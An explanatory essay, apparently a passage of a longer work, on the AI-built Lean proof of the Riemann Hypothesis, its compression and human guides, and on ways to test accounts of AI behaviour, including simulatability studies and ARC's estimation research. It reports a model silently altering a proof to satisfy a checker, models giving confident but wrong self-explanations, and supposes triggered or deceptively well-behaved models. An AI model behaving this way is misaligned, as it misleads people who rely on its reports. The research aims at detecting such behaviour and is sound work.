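To give an overview of the files, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that appeared within days of the release, draws each file as a rectangle and groups them by directory. Two files contain the whole claim. One defines the statements, and the other proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185. The longest chain of files in which each imports the next has 203 links.

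The map colours each file by area of mathematics. A program estimates the area from the names in the file, and its estimate matches a language model's reading about half the time. A language model also labelled 746 directories from a digest of the names in them. The site's advice is to use these labels as a guide, not a census. They have the same weakness as neuron labels that someone writes after reading 20 passages, since a familiar name may be prominent in a directory without mattering much to the argument there.

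Another overlay marks where the steps of Alpöge's own timeline seem to occur. It relies on a blueprint by a GitHub user, jae-63, who matched the steps to names in the code by searching the code and reading parts of it. The website describes the matches as one reader's interpretation and grades each by strength of evidence.

The map was least informative about which parts the argument needed. Its import graph shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other file, although a Hacker News comment had claimed that nothing referred to 204 of them. But the proof needed far fewer files than these imports suggest, as a much shorter version showed two days after the site last looked up the results of the checks.

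### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, again with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original and passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day after its release.

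The original is nearly 230 times as long as the compact version. Comments and blank lines can account for only a small part of the difference, so most of the original's length did not come from the difficulty of the argument. Alpöge had already written, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

A sample of files might have led a reader to suspect this. For example, the map's makers could measure how much each file repeated the previous one in the same directory. But deciding which steps are unnecessary requires knowing everything that depends on them, and that could be anywhere in 175,187 files. Sernau's team had the entire proof, a powerful model to rework it and a checker that would immediately show if a change broke something. Root.cz calls the result a new formalization.

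The readable version took the team about four times as many lines as the compact one. This fits Michie's idea of a human window between answers that take too much memory and answers that take too much calculation. A very compressed proof leaves readers more to work out themselves.

Other studies suggest that AI systems often write Lean proofs that are longer than necessary. Suppose a proof needs the same 40-line argument at three points. Writing it out each time takes 120 lines. Proving it once as a lemma, a smaller result that other proofs can cite, and citing it three times takes 43. If the proof needs the argument only once, using a separate lemma takes 41 lines, one more than writing it out directly.

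*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures both kinds of mistake in 143,439 proofs from Mathlib, 25,927 that OpenAI produced, and some smaller collections. It finds that OpenAI's proofs contain more intermediate results that save nothing and leave out more that would have saved something. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the compression available to them, and research code by people outside Mathlib achieves 61%. OpenAI's share is lower than Mathlib's. A random item from OpenAI has a higher share than a random item from Mathlib only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This rises to 36% for proofs that don't call on Lean's automatic tools. Proof length doesn't explain the gap, because Mathlib does better among long proofs too. The measure only captures repetition, so it misses savings that would take a better idea.

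Asher and Pellegrino compared four libraries written by AI systems with Mathlib and two other libraries in which people review every contribution. The AI systems stated 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate facts per theorem inside the proof itself, where no other proof can use them, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-reviewed libraries. They also marked 14% to 37% of their results as private, which stops other files from using them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-reviewed libraries.

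The code's purpose probably explains part of this. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which contain 0.89 intermediate facts per theorem, about as many as some of the AI libraries. But only 3.3% of the archive's results are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in how many results are private. Asher and Pellegrino left out projects aimed at a single theorem, which would exclude the Riemann proof, and they didn't control for subject.

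Shortening machine-made proofs is now a research problem in itself. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) describe verified proofs that run to thousands of lines and are too long to give mathematicians much insight. They trained a language model to simplify such proofs without human examples.

### What the short version removes

Shortening a proof makes its ideas easier to find but may remove evidence of how the AI system searched for them. Techno-Science suggests that an AI system might build its first proof by exploring many approaches without looking for the shortest. If Claude did this, some of the unnecessary code in the original may be left over from abandoned approaches, and Sernau's team would have removed it. The compact version also reflects how the team and Claude simplify proofs, which may have little to do with how Alpöge and Claude found one.

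Most of what outsiders know about the search comes from Alpöge. According to HeadTopics' summary of his account, serious work began on 6 October. On 20 October he turned to a question about the distribution of primes, and on 15 November he and Claude combined several methods in a way that made further progress possible. They reached the generalized hypothesis the next day. He says he set the direction and Claude went well beyond him in the final stage, proposing important ideas in areas he hadn't mastered.

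This is one participant's recollection, and it leaves open how much of the strategy was Claude's. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge's part was central and compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Nobody can settle the question from the Lean files, because a step looks the same whoever thought of it. Full records of the conversations, including the ideas that Alpöge or Claude dropped, would help.

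### Guides in ordinary language

Mathematicians wanted an explanation they could read. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. In December, MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still described the document as a real one that he had decided not to release.

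Several genuine guides followed. Rubinstein published one that he wrote with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily follow. A project named rh-lean-roadmap and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki each produced a much longer exposition. According to Root.cz, AI systems did a significant share of the work on both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by about the start of December. MeteoWeb reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note on 2 December that drew on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide.

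| Version | Length | Written by | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | Alpöge and Claude | several proof checkers |
| Readable Lean proof | about 300,000 lines | Sernau's team and Claude | proof checkers |
| Compact Lean proof | about 76,000 lines | Sernau's team and Claude | proof checkers |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | project members and AI | no full human review |
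| Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | Naskręcki and AI | no full human review |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Rubinstein and three AI systems | incomplete |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | Holtz | none reported |

The versions that people can read are the ones with the weakest checks, because a proof checker can't read English.

Rubinstein also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes it as connecting the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, two subjects number theorists have long studied. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by a high power of some number but can't be very large. In a simple version with whole numbers, a number between 0 and 999 that is divisible by 1,000 must be 0. In the proof, the constraints on divisibility and size eventually lead to estimates involving the critical value of ½.

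That paragraph explains only a small part of the proof. It could help a number theorist guess what kind of construction to expect in the Lean files, but it doesn't explain how to build the objects, which is presumably most of the difficulty. Even the 15 steps are reliable only to the extent that they match the proof the computers checked.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A mismatch of this kind had already turned up in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and published both a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't give the same argument.

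The researchers begin with a simple example, the fact that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

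This can happen because an AI system usually translates a proof by writing a Lean version, running the checker and revising until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the Lean code proves the theorem, but nothing tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If that argument has a mistake, the system can only get the checker to accept the code by departing from the argument.

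Bastounis and colleagues work through two examples from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation that sets the derivative of an unknown function in a fixed direction equal to a known function F. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper version of the proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version uses m + 5. Both versions break F into waves of different frequencies and add up one term for each frequency. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, but the faster shrinkage requires an extra derivative of F, so the Lean code proves a weaker result than the paper claims.

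The other example is a bound on an effect of the fluid's pressure. The paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, a mathematical operator. The Lean proof instead needs only an easier fact about the same operator. Its bound contains an additional quantity, which makes it hard to compare with the paper's. The system may have changed the argument to avoid formalizing the published theorem, though the code alone can't confirm that.

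The researchers don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and the differences they found look repairable. The final theorem has its own valid proof in Lean. But the written argument still needs ordinary peer review, and a reader who treats it as a description of the verified proof will be mistaken in at least these two places. Bastounis and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to help look for mismatches, and stress that the examples took careful checking by hand.

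They also argue that no general method can guarantee faithful translation. Resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve. That result concerns all possible texts. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, though it takes time.

Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, as Torres points out, but any guide to the proof reintroduces it. Translating Lean into English is no safer than the reverse, and an AI system that writes a thousand pages about a proof may produce a sensible argument that differs from the one in the code. A reader could learn number theory just as well from a correct but different argument, but couldn't use it to find out what Claude did.

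### What mathematicians have learned so far

According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the solution but found AI's role in producing it "slightly unsatisfying". He noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. In a report quoted by Off the Kuff, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

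For months, Conrad had been reading a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad considered it credible and free of major gaps. His colleague Ravi Vakil posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's release, and about eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. Number theorists could read Masullo's argument but didn't know whether it was right, whereas they knew Alpöge's was right but couldn't read it.

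Most mathematicians seem to expect that people will eventually extract the ideas from the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought this would take years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicted that mathematicians would spend the next few months searching the proof for insights. It also quotes a March interview in which Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. On that view, confirming the hypothesis is the smaller part of the reward, since nearly everyone already believed it was true.

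Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. A proof about the breakdown of flows in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable. One about Navier–Stokes was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. It may become common for proofs to appear in Lean before they appear in readable form. Computational Complexity had observed in September that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a version others could follow.

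Progress since then has been fast, which supports the optimists on that point. Within two weeks, the proof had shrunk by more than 99% and Rubinstein had a 15-step outline. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a further family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the new code compiles and depends on three outside results that Axiom assumes without proof. Root.cz cautions that someone still has to check that those assumptions match the published theorems.

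It is harder to say how much of this progress is in human understanding. AI systems helped to find the proof, shorten it and write most of the guides. Axiom's business is building AI for mathematics. Alpöge has said he wants to master the argument himself and then explain it properly. At the start of December, the people best placed to judge the written guides were still reading them.

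## How to test an account built from a sample

To test an account of an AI system's strategy, an observer usually has to work out what the account predicts and check whether the system does it. The observer rarely has a definite original to compare the account with, whereas readers of a guide to the Riemann proof can compare it with the Lean files step by step. Some predictions are much harder to get right than others.

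### Five tests for one account

Suppose an observer looks at ten positions in which a chess program could have traded queens, and concludes that it trades when it is ahead in material, meaning that its pieces are worth more than its opponent's. The weakest test of this account is whether it fits those ten positions. A bad fit refutes it, but a good fit is only weak evidence for it, because the observer devised it to fit them. A worthless rule that is right half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten choices, so someone who tries 1,000 unrelated rules like this has a 62% chance of finding at least one that does.

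A held-out test removes this advantage, since the lucky rule has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten new choices. But anyone who keeps revising an account until it passes is fitting it to the held-out outputs too. And if those outputs come from the same source as the sample, they have the same gaps.

Held-out outputs also can't separate two patterns that nearly always occur together. A program that seems to trade queens because it is ahead in material might be trading because it has good winning chances, since a material lead usually brings them. To test this, the observer can take a position where the program traded queens while a pawn up, and move an enemy rook so that the program is now losing despite its extra pawn. If it stops trading, material alone doesn't explain its choice. This tests only the explanations the observer has thought of, and moving the rook may change other things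 that affect the decision.

A person or program can test an account by deliberately searching for positions where it fails. One clear failure refutes a claim that the system always behaves a certain way, though it doesn't show how often the account fails in ordinary play. Finding no counterexample is more reassuring the more thorough the search was. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new attackers after its developers had trained it against the old ones. Some inputs that would expose a failure may also be hard to construct. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

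The strongest test of a process account is to change the system's internals. If the account is that the program keeps a running count of material, the observer can look for the part of the network that holds the count and change it without touching the board. The program should then act as if the pieces had changed. If it doesn't, either the account is wrong or the observer changed the wrong part. Even if it does, other explanations may still fit, as they did for the small XOR networks, and the result may not apply to the program's next version. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that networks with equal performance on the same task can develop very different internal solutions.

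### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose the account correctly predicts whether the program will trade queens in 85% of held-out positions. That sounds good, but if the program declines to trade 80% of the time, someone who always guesses "no trade" will be right 80% of the time. In 100 positions, the guess makes 20 errors and the account makes 15, so the account has removed a quarter of the errors:

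(0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

If the program declined 90% of the time, an account with the same 85% accuracy would be worse than guessing.

The difference could also be luck. An account whose true accuracy is 80% will get at least 85 out of 100 positions right about 13% of the time, but it has less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting at least 850 out of 1,000 right.

Always guessing the most common action is also a weak baseline. A good club player who has never seen this program might predict 83% of its choices just from knowing chess, which would make the account only two percentage points better. The grandmaster study, which had no control group, had the same problem.

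### Using an explanation to predict answers

*Simulatability* is how well a person or a model can predict a system's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests the explanations that language models give for their own answers by measuring *counterfactual simulatability*. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then either predicts the model's answer to a different question or decides that the explanation isn't enough to predict it.

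*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates the test with a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user who believes the explanation will expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about starfish is correct.

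The original test has two measures. *Precision* measures how well the observer's predictions match the model's answers, among the questions where the explanation allows a prediction. *Generality* measures how far the explanation reaches beyond the original question. Both are necessary because an explanation that covers almost nothing can easily be precise. For example, "Dolphins have fins and use them to swim" would mislead few observers, but it wouldn't help them predict the model's answers about starfish.

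The test is harder to apply when a model writes free text. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a user can expect its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony. Nobody could predict the exact wording, so the tester has to decide which features of the text to check.

A bigger problem is that an observer may not need the explanation. Most people would predict that a model will say dolphins swim, because they do. A language model acting as the observer has even more knowledge of this kind, and may also resemble the model it is predicting. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice:

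- first with the original question, the model's answer and the new question;
- then with the same information plus the explanation.

Only the improvement in the judge's accuracy counts in the explanation's favour. If a judge is right 90% of the time with an explanation and 89% without it, the explanation has helped very little. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, with both people and language models as observers.

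Recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that, for every model evaluated, the model's explanations of its own answers helped another model predict its behaviour. It also concludes that models have some self-knowledge that an outside observer can't get. Its measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is meant to stay informative as models become more capable, since a strong predictor makes few errors without help and an explanation then has little room to improve its predictions.

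*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such benefit. Its five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read transcripts from two Qwen models and judged yes-or-no claims about how altered prompts would affect the output. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations gave the simulators no advantage over the transcript alone. Explanations from versions with further training helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones worse. These explanations included confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and the claims were often wrong. The strong simulators probably did worse because they started with more correct predictions that a wrong claim could change.

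The difference may come from the kind of question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* illustrates its method with a heart-disease dataset, where a model can base its answer on a few listed facts about a patient and then name them. *Would this change your answer?* looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, which are harder to explain and which an investigator most needs explained. Even when explanations improve predictions, that supports them only as accounts of the model's behaviour.

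### Charging an account for its length

An observer can make any account accurate by adding exceptions. For example, an account might say that a chess program trades queens when it is ahead, except on move 23 and except when the enemy king is on g8. In the *compression test*, the observer adds the length of the account to the length of a list of its remaining errors, then compares the total with the length of a plain list of the outputs. If the account consists mostly of exceptions, the total is no shorter than the plain list.

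Suppose there are n positions and both sides already have a list of them, so that only the program's yes-or-no choices need recording. A plain list of these takes n bits. If an account is wrong in a fraction q of the positions, listing its errors takes about nH(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Always guessing "no trade" is wrong 20% of the time, and recording which guesses are wrong takes 0.72 bits per position. The material account is wrong 15% of the time, which takes 0.61 bits. This saves 0.11 bits per position, but the account must also be written down. "Trade queens when ahead in material" has 35 characters, or 280 bits at 8 bits per character, so the savings exceed its length only after about 2,500 positions. More positions would be needed if the reader needed an explanation of "material".

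Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) proposes a compression-based measure of how well someone understands a neural network. One stated reason is that such a measure would let a computer search for better explanations automatically.

Some policies have no short exact account. For 1,000 yes-or-no situations, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ descriptions shorter than 980 bits. So fewer than one policy in a million has an exact description more than 20 bits shorter than the 1,000-bit list of its answers. If a policy were set by a coin toss for each situation, an exact account would almost certainly be about as long as that list. Training doesn't produce policies this way, so a successful AI system's policy probably has some patterns, though parts of it may still be arbitrary.

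Failing to find a short account doesn't show that none exists. For example, a cipher can turn a 128-bit key into a billion bits that pass every practical test of randomness, yet the key and the cipher's short program are enough to reproduce them exactly.

No general method can always determine whether a list of outputs has a shorter description. Suppose a program could always confirm when a list had no description shorter than a million bits. A second program could use it to search all possible lists and print the first one confirmed. Together, the two programs would describe that list in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

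Short descriptions can also be useless in practice. The rule for building an endgame table is short, but applying it takes too much calculation for a player at the board. So a compression test for accounts that people can use has to limit both the length of the account and the work needed to get a prediction from it.

### Doing as well as a random sample

*Competing with sampling*, from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a different standard. Under this standard, an explanation of a network is good enough if a computer can use it to estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. If an output counts as 1 when it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, this average is the fraction of outputs that are catastrophic.

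ARC gives an example of how an explanation could do better than sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a catastrophic output. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

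The formal proposal is a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. A network with weights θ takes a context c, which sets the question, and a random input x. The conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that together meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

- the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
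- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the outputs;
- it is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator may take as much time as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance. The contexts prevent π from simply stating the average, because one explanation has to work for a question chosen at random from more questions than it has room to answer individually.

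ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but offers an illustration. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. Without an explanation of why the other inputs should behave the same way, a mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest.

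ARC expects that such an explanation could be as large as the network and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Only the estimator has to use it, so an explanation could meet ARC's standard without giving anyone a usable account.

ARC's first test cases involved no training. One was to estimate how often a random direction lies on the correct side of each of several random planes. Another was to estimate the average output of a network with random weights. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* starts with the averages, variances and more complex correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network.

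For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same compute. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method also worked well for rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, it had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost always miss.

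ARC has since launched a contest to improve on these results. It starts with networks of eight hidden layers, and later rounds will have at least $100,000 in prizes. But random networks haven't learned anything, so they have no strategy to explain. ARC hopes to adapt its methods to each step of training, and says good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

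In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC has not managed to understand it fully.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | Estimate from the weights, compared with sampling |
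|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | about as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | no adequate estimate |

The 10-parameter network reads two numbers and should pick the smaller. Its weights divide the possible pairs into a few regions, and in each region the network subtracts a multiple of one number from a multiple of the other. In most regions this always gives the right answer, but in two, the multiples should be equal and instead differ by up to about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong when the two numbers are nearly the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Matching that precision with random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

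ARC also applies a version of the compression test called *surprise accounting*, which adds up the surprising facts that an explanation relies on and whatever remains surprising once the explanation is known. For the 10-parameter network, the explanation relies on 14 bits of information about the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits about which multiples are larger, and 22 bits about the near-equality in the two remaining regions. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the bits of selection that training put into the network, and thinks 40 is plausibly about right here.

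Checking every region doesn't work for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC found several neurons that track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. It used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. Most of the original network's other neurons have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and ARC couldn't match them to the neurons in its own design. Anyone can measure the original network's accuracy to within about half a percentage point by running it on 10,000 random sequences. ARC can't yet calculate that accuracy from the weights with a comparable amount of compute, and would consider it a major breakthrough to do so.

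Readers have made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One fitted a formula that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons' activity. Another set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so the smaller inputs seem to cause its mistakes. The same reader found that disabling neurons nearly always reduced accuracy badly, so an account of only a few neurons can't be complete. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the accuracy that derived these patterns from the weights instead of just observing them. The further analysis that followed didn't include one.

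### Facts about the data

The 432-parameter network does a self-contained task on random numbers. Language models learn from text, which adds a difficulty that David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025 very sceptical of its plans, describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why the text was like that. An explanation has to accept some such facts as given. But if it also accepted as given that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, it could fail to reveal that the model behaves well only to deceive.

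In a 2026 reply, ARC argued that the two cases differ in complexity. The fact about "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC would accept only simple facts about the data and explain all the computation that builds on them. This answer follows the reasoning of the compression test and seems sensible, but it is untested. ARC says it could test it quickly once it can explain networks whose tasks don't depend on outside data, which it can't yet do even for a network with 432 parameters. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

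In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, who returned to the job in 2026, describes the research as two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, and the director puts the odds of that at "less than 50-50". The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
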